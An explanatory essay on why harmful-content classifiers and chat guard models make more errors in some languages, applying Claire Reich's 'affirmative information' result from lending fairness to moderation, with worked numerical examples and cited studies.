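# Does more training data close error-rate gaps between languages in harmful-content classifiers?

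## Harmful-content classifiers, their errors, and under-represented languages

A harmful-content classifier is a model that scores text for harm, such as hate speech, threats or unsafe requests, so that a platform can flag it, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Social media companies use these models because their users post far more than people could review. AI companies use a type called a guard model, which checks users' prompts to a chat system and the system's answers. Both kinds make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

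Suppose a platform's classifier catches 80% of the hate speech written in English but only 55% of the hate speech in Amharic. The usual remedy, often a sensible one, is to buy more labelled Amharic data, meaning posts that Amharic speakers have marked as hateful or harmless. But the number of training examples is only one possible cause of the gap. A six-word sarcastic post may be impossible to judge without the thread around it, however many other posts the model has seen. Hateful posts may also be rarer in one language than in the other. Claire Lazar Reich's statistical result on "affirmative information" concerns how much is known about each case and how common positives (here, hateful posts) are, not the number of training examples.

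### From text to flag

Developers usually build a classifier on top of a language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of many languages by predicting words in a large amount of web text. They then train it further on labelled examples. When a new post arrives, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network uses them to compute a score between 0 and 1. The system flags the post if its score is above a set value, called the cutoff.

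Even tokenisation, the step that splits text into smaller units called tokens, favours some languages. Roy and Roy (2026) illustrate this in *Structural Silence* with the error message "list index out of range", which is 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali, so the model has to assemble the Bengali meaning from smaller pieces.

Chat prompts go through much the same steps. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran five open systems, three of them guard models, on hate speech test suites in eleven languages. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems, though they tested none of its products. The suites include harmless look-alikes: posts that quote hate to condemn it, negate a hateful statement, or swear without malice. One guard model, PolyGuard, gives a probability that a request is harmful, and the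 researchers flagged anything at 0.5 or above. Qwen3Guard returns a verdict instead, so the operator sets the cutoff by choosing whether to flag only "Unsafe" or "Controversial" as well. When only "Unsafe" counted, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard flagged 40–50% of the look-alikes in ten of the languages. Counting "Controversial" too raised that to 78–85% without any change to the model.

The right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of error is. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, start from a cutoff of 0.5, which is right when the scores are true probabilities and a miss is exactly as bad as a wrongful flag. An operator who thinks a wrongful flag is three times as bad as a miss should move the cutoff to 0.75, because leaving the text up does more expected harm than flagging it only when the score is above that point.

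### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier runs over 10,000 posts in one language, of which 1,000 are truly harmful. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of posts that are truly harmful, here 10%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, the other 20%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 450 of 9,000, or 5%.

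Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged posts that are truly harmful, here 800 of 1,250, or 64%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged posts that are truly harmless, here 8,550 of 8,750, or about 98%. Even with an FPR of 5%, more than a third of this classifier's flags are wrong because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones nine to one.

Calibration is a property of a classifier's scores and doesn't depend on a cutoff. Scores are calibrated if, at every value, they match the share of texts that are harmful, so that about 30% of texts scored 30% are harmful. A classifier can be calibrated in one language but not in another. Barocas and colleagues note that ordinary training often produces scores that are roughly calibrated within each group, provided the model can tell which group a case belongs to. A model can easily tell what language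 a text is in, so one might expect calibration within each language to take little extra work.

It doesn't always. One of the systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested, a multilingual toxicity classifier, typically gave harmless look-alikes a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the same 0.5 cutoff for both, it missed 54% of the implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or insults) in French and 25% in Portuguese, while it flagged 42% of the French look-alikes and 58% of the Portuguese ones. These are deliberately hard cases, so they cannot show how well calibrated the scores are on ordinary traffic, but a shared cutoff clearly meant different things in the two languages. A lower cutoff for French would catch more hate and silence more harmless speech. It would not help the classifier tell them apart, and in French a random hateful case outscored a random harmless one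 only 53% of the time. (This measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the cutoff moves. A coin toss would score 50%.)

### Where the data comes from

A classifier learns from pretraining text and then from labelled examples, and developers evaluate it on a held-out test set. English dominates all three, though by different margins.

Researchers usually estimate how much pretraining text a language has from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a language benchmark from the translation company RWS, compares each language's share of the archive with its number of speakers. For labelled data, *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) counts 135 datasets of hate speech and other abuse in 36 languages. The table below combines figures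 from both papers for a few languages; the last column leaves out datasets that mix languages.

| Language | Speakers, millions (Burkert and colleagues) | Share of Common Crawl, % (Burkert and colleagues) | Hate speech datasets (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 55 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 8 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 1 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 3 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 5 |
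| Thai | 70 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053 | 0 |

An under-represented language is one with little text or few labelled examples in the training data, though it may have many speakers. Bengali has about 242 million native speakers but, according to Roy and Roy, makes up less than 0.5% of the world's web content. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) lists Panjabi at 0.0074% of the archive, behind Welsh at 0.0094%. Fijian and Dzongkha, at the bottom of the *M-GATE* list, have 0.0001% each. Some languages, such as Buginese and Chokwe, have no figure because they are not among the 160 languages that the archive's detector recognises.

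Common Crawl is only a proxy for a given model's training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the language mix in particular models' training data by having the models generate random text and counting the languages that appear. English also dominates in these estimates. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and the quality of the result correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. Translation is a different task from moderation, but a model that loses the meaning of a sentence is likely to struggle to judge whether it is a threat.

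Datasets that people have compiled and shared are more skewed toward English than the raw web. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets of all kinds, English-only material makes up 57.4% of the volume, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers. The corresponding figures for Arabic are 0.2%, 0.7% and 4.1%. For hate speech datasets, an earlier review by Tonneau and colleagues found that the English bias was shrinking, but Wang and colleagues found that the English share was holding steady, with only one dataset each for Bengali, Urdu, Hausa and nine other languages or varieties.

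Counts of datasets also don't show how large each one is. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a study of 14 languages, used 360,494 labelled examples in English, 7,000 in Persian and 5,014 in Malay. These figures cover only the data used in one study, but they suggest how large the gap is, with more than 50 times as many examples in English as in either of the other two languages.

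Labelled datasets are a poor guide to prevalence. More than half of those in Wang and colleagues' survey (73 of 135) used keyword searches to find posts, which turn up far more hate than a random sample would. Bokaei and colleagues then balanced their training sets, with equal numbers of hateful and other posts wherever the data allowed. That is a reasonable way to train a model, but the researchers chose the even split, so it doesn't show how common hate is on a platform. If developers test on the same mix, precision will also look higher than it would be on the platform. With the same TPR and FPR, the classifier in the table of counts would have a precision of 94% on a half-hateful test set, compared with 64% on the platform.

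Test sets are also scarce, and a classifier's TPR is unknown in any language without one. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 AI safety datasets, for training and testing, were in English only. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), describes multilingual safety tests that include XSafety with 10 languages, LinguaSafe with 12 and PolygloToxicityPrompts with 17. It finds fewer such tests for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions.

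A small test set can also suggest gaps between languages that don't exist. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%, with 100 test cases in each. Chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a language whose true error rate is 10 points higher requires about 200 cases per language, and that a 5-point difference requires about 800. The platform with the Amharic problem should check the size of its Amharic test set before spending money on a fix.

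### What the errors cost

When a classifier misses a threat, the threat stays up and its target goes unprotected. Flagging a harmless post silences its author. In a chat system, a miss lets a dangerous request reach the model, and a wrongful flag denies a user an answer they should have received.

The most serious documented misses come from places in conflict. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting the Tigrayan community, while its algorithms amplified that content. Sabadin and colleagues compare this case with Myanmar, where an assessment commissioned by Facebook found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. They argue that in both places, the communities most exposed were those whose languages the systems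 served least. Moderation also involves staff and policies, so a classifier's TPR alone does not explain either disaster.

Wrongful flags tend to be less well documented, since a deleted joke or news item rarely prompts a human rights inquiry. AfriHate, a 2025 paper presenting hate speech data in fifteen African languages, does describe censorship in the Global South by systems that spot keywords out of context. The clearest figures are for Arabic. On the test suite, PolyGuard flagged 69% of 882 harmless Arabic texts that resembled hate speech, so a person who quoted an insult to condemn it stood a good chance of being flagged. It also missed 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, against less than 6% in every other language except Hindi. Arabic speakers sorted the same cases with a balanced accuracy (the average of their success on hateful and on harmless ones) of 86%, so the texts were generally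 clear to human readers.

That evidence calls for some care because the cases are written examples, PolyGuard was built to judge requests to chatbots, and Arabic has far more data than Amharic or Hausa. PolyGuard also over-flagged in every language. The differences between languages in wrongful flags were no larger than chance would produce, but the differences in missed hate were. The test therefore shows that PolyGuard often wrongly flags Arabic, but not that it does so more often than in the other languages. Classifiers can also do worse on some dialects of English, the language with the most data, as the record on African American English shows.

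### Equal by which rate?

A classifier can flag few harmless texts in a language and still miss much of the harmful content, so its false-positive rate alone can make it look fairer to that language than it is. In Hindi written in Latin script, the larger version of Qwen3Guard flagged only 20% of the harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, its lowest rate for any of the eleven languages, but it missed 77% of the implicit hate.

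It would be convenient to equalise everything at once, but prevalence gets in the way. Take the classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% to a second language, where only 2% of posts are harmful, and suppose both rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 posts it catches 160 of the 200 harmful ones and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Precision drops from 64% to 25%. Three out of four flags in the second language now fall on people who did nothing wrong, although the TPR and FPR are identical. To restore a precision of 64% and still catch 80% of the harm, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.9%, and then it would no longer match. The arithmetic follows from one formula:

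precision = (TPR × prevalence) / (TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

Barocas and colleagues prove that if prevalence differs between two groups, TPR, FPR and precision can all be equal only when the classifier never flags a harmless text or never catches a harmful one. No working hate-speech classifier meets the first condition, and nobody would want one that met the second. A platform therefore has to decide which inequality matters most to it. If its main worry is people left unprotected, as in Ethiopia, the TPR gap matters most, and Reich's remedy is meant to close it.

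## How uncertainty lowers both true and false positive rates for lower-mean groups

Reich developed the remedy for lending in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021), revised in October 2024. A lender must choose which applicants to approve without knowing who will repay, and an approval corresponds to a flag in moderation. A positive is an applicant who would repay, and a group's base rate is its share of such applicants. The TPR is therefore the share of applicants who would repay that get a loan, and the FPR is the share of those who would default that get one. The arithmetic is the same in moderation, even though people want approvals and don't want flags.

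The paper starts with data from the US Census Bureau's Survey of Income and Program Participation. Reich counted adults as creditworthy if they had paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills in every month of 2014. A logistic regression then estimated each person's chance of being creditworthy from total assets, total debt and monthly income, without using education. Reich compared people who had studied beyond high school (group H, 55% of the sample) with people who had not (group L). At every lending cutoff, L had a lower TPR and a lower FPR, meaning that creditworthy people in L were less likely to get a loan than creditworthy people in H, and the same was true of future defaulters.

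Group L has the lower mean because fewer of its members pay all their bills. Reich calls its lower true positive rate the "disparate impact of uncertainty."

### Each group's predictions shrink towards its own mean

Let A stand for an applicant's ability to repay, X for the data that the lender holds on the applicant, and G for the applicant's group. The best prediction anyone can make from X is E[A|X], the average ability of all the people who have the same data. Actual ability is that prediction plus a residual, ε, which the data leave unexplained:

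A = E[A|X] + ε

The residual is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the variance of A is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the residual, and predictions vary less than ability does. If X were worthless, every applicant's prediction would be the overall average. When the data are useful but imperfect, very able applicants tend to get predictions that are above average but too low, and very weak applicants tend to get predictions that are below average but too high. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

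The mean towards which uncertainty pulls predictions depends on how X relates to the groups. If X is unrelated to G, predictions follow the same distribution in both groups. But income is correlated with education, so L's predictions are lower on average. If X accounts for the whole difference in ability between the groups, each group's predictions centre on that group's mean. Uncertainty then pulls an able L applicant's prediction down towards a lower mean than an equally able H applicant's.

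Hiding group membership does not change this. When X accounts for the whole difference, E[A|X] = E[A|X, G], so a lender who knows X learns nothing more about ability from G. Deleting G from the dataset therefore changes no predictions. Reich also proves that a lender who could see G would still choose the same cutoff for both groups.

In a hypothetical example, groups H and L each have 1,000 loan applicants. In both groups, applicants with high incomes repay 90% of the time and those with low incomes repay 60% of the time. H has 800 applicants with high incomes, and L has 400. The lender knows only applicants' incomes and approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so it approves all the high-income applicants and only them.

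| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 840 | 720 |
| Approved | 800 | 400 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 360 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| NPV | 40% | 40% |
| TPR | 86% | 50% |
| FPR | 50% | 14% |

This lender treats any two people with the same income identically, and its scores are calibrated in both groups. It still turns away half of the good borrowers in L, compared with one in seven in H. The good borrowers it rejects in L have low incomes, and the lender can't distinguish them from the low-income applicants who will default. The false positive rate is lower in L too, because most of L's defaulters also have low incomes.

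The pattern does not depend on having only two income bands. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with a calibrated score, a cutoff of 0.5, and two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The group with the lower base rate has a false positive rate of 9.3%, compared with 26.7% in the other group, and a false negative rate of 52.6%, compared with 28.2%.

Reich's first proposition includes the claim that predictions within each group always vary less than ability does, but this needs a condition that the paper leaves out. The claim holds if X accounts for the whole group difference, but it can fail if the same data mean different things in the two groups. For example, if income determined repayment in H, but everyone in L had the same ability regardless of income, a group-blind model would still give people in L different predictions based on their income.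 The theorem doesn't rely on this claim.

### The theorem and its proof

Bayes' rule links the chance that a creditworthy applicant gets approval to the chance that an approved applicant is creditworthy. For any group, it gives

TPR = precision × (share approved ÷ base rate)

In the example, this comes to 0.90 × (0.40 ÷ 0.72) = 50% for L and 0.90 × (0.80 ÷ 0.84) = 86% for H. Approvals are equally reliable in both groups (0.90), so the whole gap comes from the ratio in parentheses.

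The bracket is also a test for over-representation. L is over-represented if its share of all approvals is greater than its share of all creditworthy applicants, and this happens exactly when the bracket is larger for L than for H. In the example it is 0.56 for L and 0.95 for H, so L is far from over-represented. The false negative rate has a similar formula:

false negative rate = (1 − NPV) × (share rejected ÷ base rate)

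Reich's Lemma 1 applies to decisions that do not over-represent L. For these decisions, L must have a lower true positive rate than H if its precision is lower than H's or its negative predictive value is no higher than H's.

Without over-representation, L's bracketed term is no larger than H's. Its precision is lower, so its TPR, which is the product of the two, must be lower too.

The argument from NPV starts with the false negative rate, which is 1 − NPV times the share of the group rejected, divided by the group's base rate. L has the lower base rate, so if its bracket is no larger than H's, the lender must approve a smaller share of L and reject a larger one. If NPV is no higher in L, then 1 − NPV is at least as large there as in H. L therefore has a higher false negative rate than H, and so a lower TPR, as in the example, where NPV is 40% in both groups.

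Theorem 1 is the lemma turned round. If L's TPR is not lower than H's, then at least one of these must be true:

- L is over-represented among approvals.
- Precision is at least as high in L as in H, and NPV is strictly higher in L.

The proof assumes that the base rates differ and that each group's TPR and FPR lie strictly between 0 and 1. It doesn't depend on how the lender decides, so the theorem would apply equally to a neural network, a loan officer or random selection.

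A lender can meet the over-representation condition by setting a more lenient cutoff for L, which Reich calls affirmative action. The condition on precision and NPV leads to the remedy Reich calls affirmative information, which is to acquire more data about individuals in the disadvantaged group so that predictions about them become more accurate. In the theorem, "accurate" refers only to precision and NPV, both of which depend on the base rate as well as the quality of the scores. Precision is usually harder to raise in L because rarer positives lower it, as they did in the earlier example of two languages with the same error rates.

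### Necessary conditions, not sufficient ones

Theorem 1 lists what must be true if the gap has closed, but meeting a condition does not guarantee that the gap will close. The lending example can show how much this distinction matters.

The lender could buy rent records for the 600 low-income applicants in L and approve those with a clean record, 95% of whom will repay. The next table compares the results if it finds 100 such applicants, if it finds 280, and if it instead buys no records and approves 300 of the 600 by lottery. Its decisions about H are the same in all three cases.

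| | Approved | Precision | NPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, income only | 800 | 90% | 40% | 86% | 50% |
| L, income only | 400 | 90% | 40% | 50% | 14% |
| L, 100 clean rent records | 500 | 91% | 47% | 63% | 16% |
| L, 280 clean rent records | 680 | 92% | 71% | 87% | 19% |
| L, 300 approved by lottery | 700 | 77% | 40% | 75% | 57% |

With 100 clean records, precision and NPV are both higher in L than in H, so the accuracy condition holds, but L's TPR is still 23 points below H's. Closing that gap takes 280 clean records. The lottery satisfies the other condition, over-representation, since L now makes up 46.7% of approvals and 46.2% of creditworthy applicants, but L's TPR remains 11 points below H's. Over-representation can also occur without anyone trying to help L. In Reich's example, two equally large groups have base rates of 10% and 90%, and a lender approves nearly everyone.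 Half of the approvals then go to the group with a tenth of the creditworthy applicants.

Even with 280 clean records, the FPR in L is only 19%, against 50% in H. More information could not have brought the two rates level without over-representation, and the reason is visible if the bracket is written out another way:

share approved ÷ base rate = TPR + FPR × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, everything on the right is equal except the last fraction, which is larger where the base rate is lower. The lower-mean group therefore has the larger bracket, meaning it is over-represented. Reich's Proposition 2 is slightly more general and covers any case where both rates are at least as high in L as in H.

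*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 for the group with the 30% base rate brings its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, both close to the other group's. The published rates imply that this change roughly doubles the share of the 30% base-rate group above the cutoff, from 21% to 41%, and lowers the group's precision from 68.5% to about 54%.

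Reich treats the result for false positive rates as a side issue and proves it in an appendix. That makes sense for lending, because a creditworthy applicant loses something when rejected, while someone who would default has a weaker claim to a loan. In moderation, a false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong, so the false positive rate should be a main concern.

### The normal model

Theorem 1 gives no sizes. To get them, Reich adds two assumptions: that X accounts for the whole difference in ability between the groups, and that the prediction and the residual both follow normal distributions (bell curves). The prediction, now called the signal and written S, has mean μ and variance σ²_S in a given group. The residual has mean 0 and variance σ²_ε. The quantity that matters is the share of the variance in ability that the data explain:

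γ = σ²_S ÷ (σ²_S + σ²_ε)

For an applicant whose true ability is a, the expected signal is then

E[S | A = a] = (1 − γ)μ + γa

The signal is a weighted average of the group's mean and the applicant's own ability. It gets closer to the applicant's ability as γ approaches 1 and closer to the group's mean as γ approaches 0.

If μ is 0 in H and −1 in L, and γ is 0.5 in both, an applicant with ability 1 has an expected signal of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in H and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0 in L. The gap of 0.5 is (1 − γ) times the difference between the means, and is the same at every level of ability. If the lender then learns more about L, so that γ rises to 0.8 there, the L applicant's expected signal becomes 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, which is above the H applicant's 0.5.

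Better data do not help everyone in L, because they separate people more and give some of them lower expected signals. With γ at 0.8 in L, expected signals are higher in L than in H only for people with ability above about 0.67. The expected signal of an L applicant with ability −1 stays at −1, and that of an applicant with ability −2 drops from −1.5 to −1.8.

To calculate error rates from signals, Reich counts anyone with ability above 0 as qualified and considers two cutoffs. In a "lemon-dropping" market, the lender uses a cutoff of −1 and rejects only the applicants who look worst. In a "cherry-picking" market, it uses a cutoff of +1 and approves only those who look best. Each group has a total variance of 2. Reich treats signals among qualified applicants as normally distributed, which is only approximately right, but the rates in the table are exact.

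| | TPR, cutoff −1 | FPR, cutoff −1 | TPR, cutoff +1 | FPR, cutoff +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, γ = 0.5 | 97% | 71% | 29% | 2.5% |
| L, γ = 0.5 | 88% | 38% | 9% | 0.3% |
| L, γ = 0.8 | 98% | 35% | 23% | 0.1% |

When the data are equally good for both groups, a qualified H applicant is 1.1 times as likely as a qualified L applicant to get a loan from the lemon-dropper, and 3.4 times as likely to get one from the cherry-picker. A cutoff of +1 is one standard deviation above the average signal in H but two above the average in L. When the data are only moderately informative, few L applicants, even able ones, have signals that far above their group's average.

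Raising γ to 0.8 in L closes the TPR gap at the low cutoff and most of it at the high one. Reich describes the resulting rates as approximately the same, which slightly overstates the similarity between 23% and 29%. L's FPR falls slightly at both cutoffs instead of rising to meet H's, because the same information that helps identify good borrowers also helps identify bad ones.

### The older theory of statistical discrimination

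The formula for the expected signal appears in Aigner and Cain (1977). *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* considers an employer who can't observe a worker's skill, only a test score that equals skill plus random error. The employer also knows the worker's group, which is Black or white in the paper's running example. The best estimate of skill combines the worker's score with the group's average, giving the average more weight when the test is less reliable. If one group's average is lower, its members are paid less than members of the other group at every level of skill.

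In that model, the group's average matters only because the employer uses group membership. A test score is an unbiased measure of skill, so two equally skilled workers have the same expected score whatever their group. If the employer had to ignore group membership, the gap would vanish. Reich's lender has no unbiased measure, only income, assets and debts, which differ between the groups even among people who would all repay. These data already reflect the group averages, so deleting the group label doesn't remove their influence.

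Aigner and Cain were reluctant to call the result economic discrimination because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. On their assumptions, paying equal wages for equal test scores would overpay the lower-mean group. They still found it "profoundly disturbing" that equally skilled people should get unequal pay, but took some comfort that employers learn more about their workers over time, which raises γ, and that the gap disappears with perfect information. They also suggested that large gaps ought to create a market for tests tailored to particular groups, and mentioned tests in foreign workers' native languages as a precedent. This is close to affirmative information, although they proposed it as something competition might bring about, not as a policy.

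They doubted that equal γ was realistic, citing evidence which suggested that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white ones. Under Reich's formula, lowering γ in L from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce the expected signal of the L applicant with ability 1 to −0.4. Unequal information can also create a gap between groups with identical skills. In an extreme case that Aigner and Cain describe, the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, and the employer hires only people with above-average predicted skill. The employer therefore hires half of the first group and nobody from the second.

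### The lending experiment

Reich used the census survey again to compare the two remedies. The lender earns 1 for every good loan and loses k for every default, so its profit is TP − k × FP, where TP and FP are the numbers of good and bad loans. It maximizes expected profit by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is above k ÷ (k + 1). This cutoff is 50% if a default costs as much as a good loan earns, and 90% if it costs nine times as much. Reich varied k and ran three schemes at each value.

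- Under blind prediction, the lender scored everyone on assets, debt and income, and used one cutoff.
- Under affirmative action, it kept those scores but chose a separate cutoff for each group, the most accurate pair that gave both groups the same TPR.
- Under affirmative information, it kept the original scores for H and trained new ones for L on a much richer set of variables from the survey. These covered household finances in more detail, and also food security, family structure and participation in social programmes.

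The affirmative information scheme gave the lender more information about each person in L, but it did not increase the number of people to train on.

Blind prediction gave H the higher TPR throughout. Affirmative action closed the gap by design, but it did so by lowering H's TPR as well as raising L's, so creditworthy applicants in H lost some access to loans. It also tended to reduce the total number of good loans, and it reduced profit at many values of k. Affirmative information left H's TPR almost unchanged from blind prediction and raised L's above its level under both other schemes, except at the lowest values of k. Profit rose at every k because the lender made more good loans and about the same number of bad ones.

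The experiment only approximates lending. It uses one survey and substitutes paying household bills for repaying a loan. Reich also knew the outcome for everyone, whereas a real lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The affirmative information scheme also doesn't guarantee that the two TPRs will be equal. The comparison is still informative because both remedies start from the same scores for the same people.

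*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports a parallel to the finding that affirmative action disadvantages the higher-mean group. Reweighting, which changes how much each training example counts, lowered the false negative rate in groups with lower base rates, by 11.2 percentage points where those groups were minorities, and raised it in groups with higher base rates. When the higher-base-rate group was the minority, 74% of the narrowing of the gap between groups came from the rise in that group's false negative rate.

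In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit files of 50 million US consumers to mortgage and property records. They estimate that the random error in a widely used credit score has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority mortgage applicants as for others. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally noisy for everyone shrank the gaps in approval rates for disadvantaged groups by up to half. Among minority applicants, nearly half of the additional approvals went to people whom lenders had been rejecting even though a loan to them was worth making.

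Blattner and Nelson attributed most of the noise to thin credit files and found that training a separate model for each group did little to help. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, had more success with modelling. Their machine learning model predicted default more accurately than a standard score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, which they attributed to its better performance on low-quality data. Theorem 1 requires more accurate predictions, whether they come from more data or better modelling.

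### Low cutoffs and the cost of data

Reich cautions that affirmative information may work less well when cutoffs are far below the average score, and that the data cost money.

When the cutoff is low, collecting more data on the lower-mean group can even reduce its TPR. If the invented lender that knows only incomes lowers its cutoff from 80% to 50%, everyone in both groups gets a loan, because even low-income applicants have a 60% chance of repaying. Both TPRs are then 100%. Now suppose the lender buys the rent records for L. 280 of L's low-income applicants have clean records and still get loans. The other 320 now have only a 29% chance of repaying, so the lender rejects them, including 94 who would have repaid. L's TPR drops to 87% while H's stays at 100%. Without the rent records, those 94 people got loans because their scores were close to the group's average, which was above the cutoff.

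In Reich's experiment, the cutoff is well below the average only at the lowest values of k, where a default costs the lender little compared with what a good loan earns. Affirmative information lost its advantage in L's TPR at these same values.

The profits in the experiment leave out what the lender would have to pay for the extra data, which Reich notes would reduce them. Applicants may also not want to disclose some of the variables, such as whether they have enough to eat. A lender can save money by collecting extra data on only some applicants. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Garg and colleagues, 2019) studies decision makers who have a limited budget for further screening, and recommends spending it on applicants near the margin, where an additional fact could change the decision. This produced better allocations on both synthetic and real data. Under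 this approach, the invented lender would not have had to check anyone with a high income.

Sometimes lenders can't buy the missing data because they don't exist yet. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that lenders could approve some people with relatively low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. Each of these loans gives the borrower a repayment history, which is new information about that person and the kind of data that Reich's remedy requires. It also gives the lender another labelled example for training its model, which may improve other applicants' scores but adds no new information about those applicants.

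## What the result predicts when the groups are languages

A flag burdens a post's author and protects someone else, usually the person or group the post attacks. The two error rates in Reich's result therefore concern different people when the result is applied to moderation instead of lending.

| | Lending | Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive case | Applicant who would repay | Harmful post |
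| Positive decision | Loan | Flag |
| Who loses when TPR is low | Good borrowers | Targets of harmful posts |
| Who loses when FPR is high | The lender | Authors of harmless posts |
| Lower-mean group | Group in which fewer people repay | Language in which fewer posts are harmful |
| Information about each case | Income, assets, debts | The text, its thread, the account's history |

If Reich's pattern holds, a hateful post is more likely to stay up in a language where hate is rare, and a harmless post is less likely to come down.

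A language can have a lower mean without being under-represented in the training data. English has more training data than any other language, but in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled only 0.19% of English tweets from a single day as hateful, compared with 0.60% of French tweets. Reich's mechanism would therefore put English at a disadvantage relative to French. The ranking can also change with the definition of hate. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) put German at 1.0% for the same day, four times the later figure of 0.25%, largely because it counted attacks on political groups and Twitter's policy, used for the later figure, did not.

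A platform can't delete the language of a post from its data the way Reich's lender could delete education, because the language is evident from the text. A calibrated model will therefore treat the language as evidence. Suppose a certain phrase is 50 times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones in each of two languages. If 2% of posts in the first language are hateful, a post with the phrase has a 50.5% chance of being hateful. If 0.5% are hateful in the second, the chance there is only 20%, because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by a wider margin. With a cutoff of 50%, the platform flags the first post and leaves the second one up.

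### Two languages with one cutoff

Suppose two invented languages each have 100,000 posts, and the classifier's scores are calibrated in both. In language A, 2% of posts are harmful. The classifier scores 1,000 posts at 90%, of which 900 are harmful, and 5,500 posts at 20%, of which 1,100 are harmful. In language B, 0.5% of posts are harmful. The classifier scores 150 posts at 90%, of which 135 are harmful, and 1,825 posts at 20%, of which 365 are harmful. All other posts in both languages are harmless and score zero. The platform flags only the posts that score 90%.

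| | Flagged | Harmful and flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 45% | 0.10% | 90% | 98.9% |
| B | 150 | 135 | 27% | 0.015% | 90% | 99.6% |
| B, better information | 250 | 225 | 45% | 0.025% | 90% | 99.7% |
| B, lottery among middle posts | 600 | 225 | 45% | 0.38% | 37.5% | 99.7% |

B meets the accuracy condition in Reich's Theorem 1 because its precision equals A's and its NPV is higher, but its TPR is still 18 points lower. Under the theorem, B's TPR can match A's only if B meets this condition or is over-represented among the flags. The condition is very easy to meet here because hate is rare in B, which makes NPV high. A classifier that never flagged anything in B would have an NPV of 99.5%, which is also higher than A's.

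This makes the theorem less useful for predicting how moderation classifiers behave. In the lending examples most people repaid, so a high NPV required some predictive accuracy. When well under 1% of posts are harmful, almost any classifier meets the NPV half of the condition, and only the precision half is a real constraint. The prediction that B will have a lower TPR therefore rests mainly on Reich's account of how uncertain predictions shrink towards each group's mean, which requires stronger assumptions than the theorem.

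On the other hand, moderation is an extreme case of what Reich calls a cherry-picking market, where the effect is largest. A cutoff of 50% is a hundred times the average risk of a post in B. Reich warns that extra information can backfire when cutoffs are below the average risk, but moderation cutoffs are hardly ever that low. Even a review queue that took every post scoring above 5% would have a cutoff ten times B's average.

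The third row of the table shows the effect of affirmative information. Suppose the platform starts looking at the thread around each post in B, and this singles out 100 of the posts that had scored 20%. Ninety of them are harmful, so all 100 now score 90%, and the other posts that had scored 20% drop to about 16%. B's TPR rises to 45%, the same as A's, while its FPR stays at a quarter of A's. The platform has more information about individual posts in B, but it has added no training examples, and prevalence is unchanged.

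A platform with no new information could reach the same TPR by flagging 450 of the 1,825 middle posts at random. It would then wrongly flag 375 posts in B, while a platform with the better information would wrongly flag 25.

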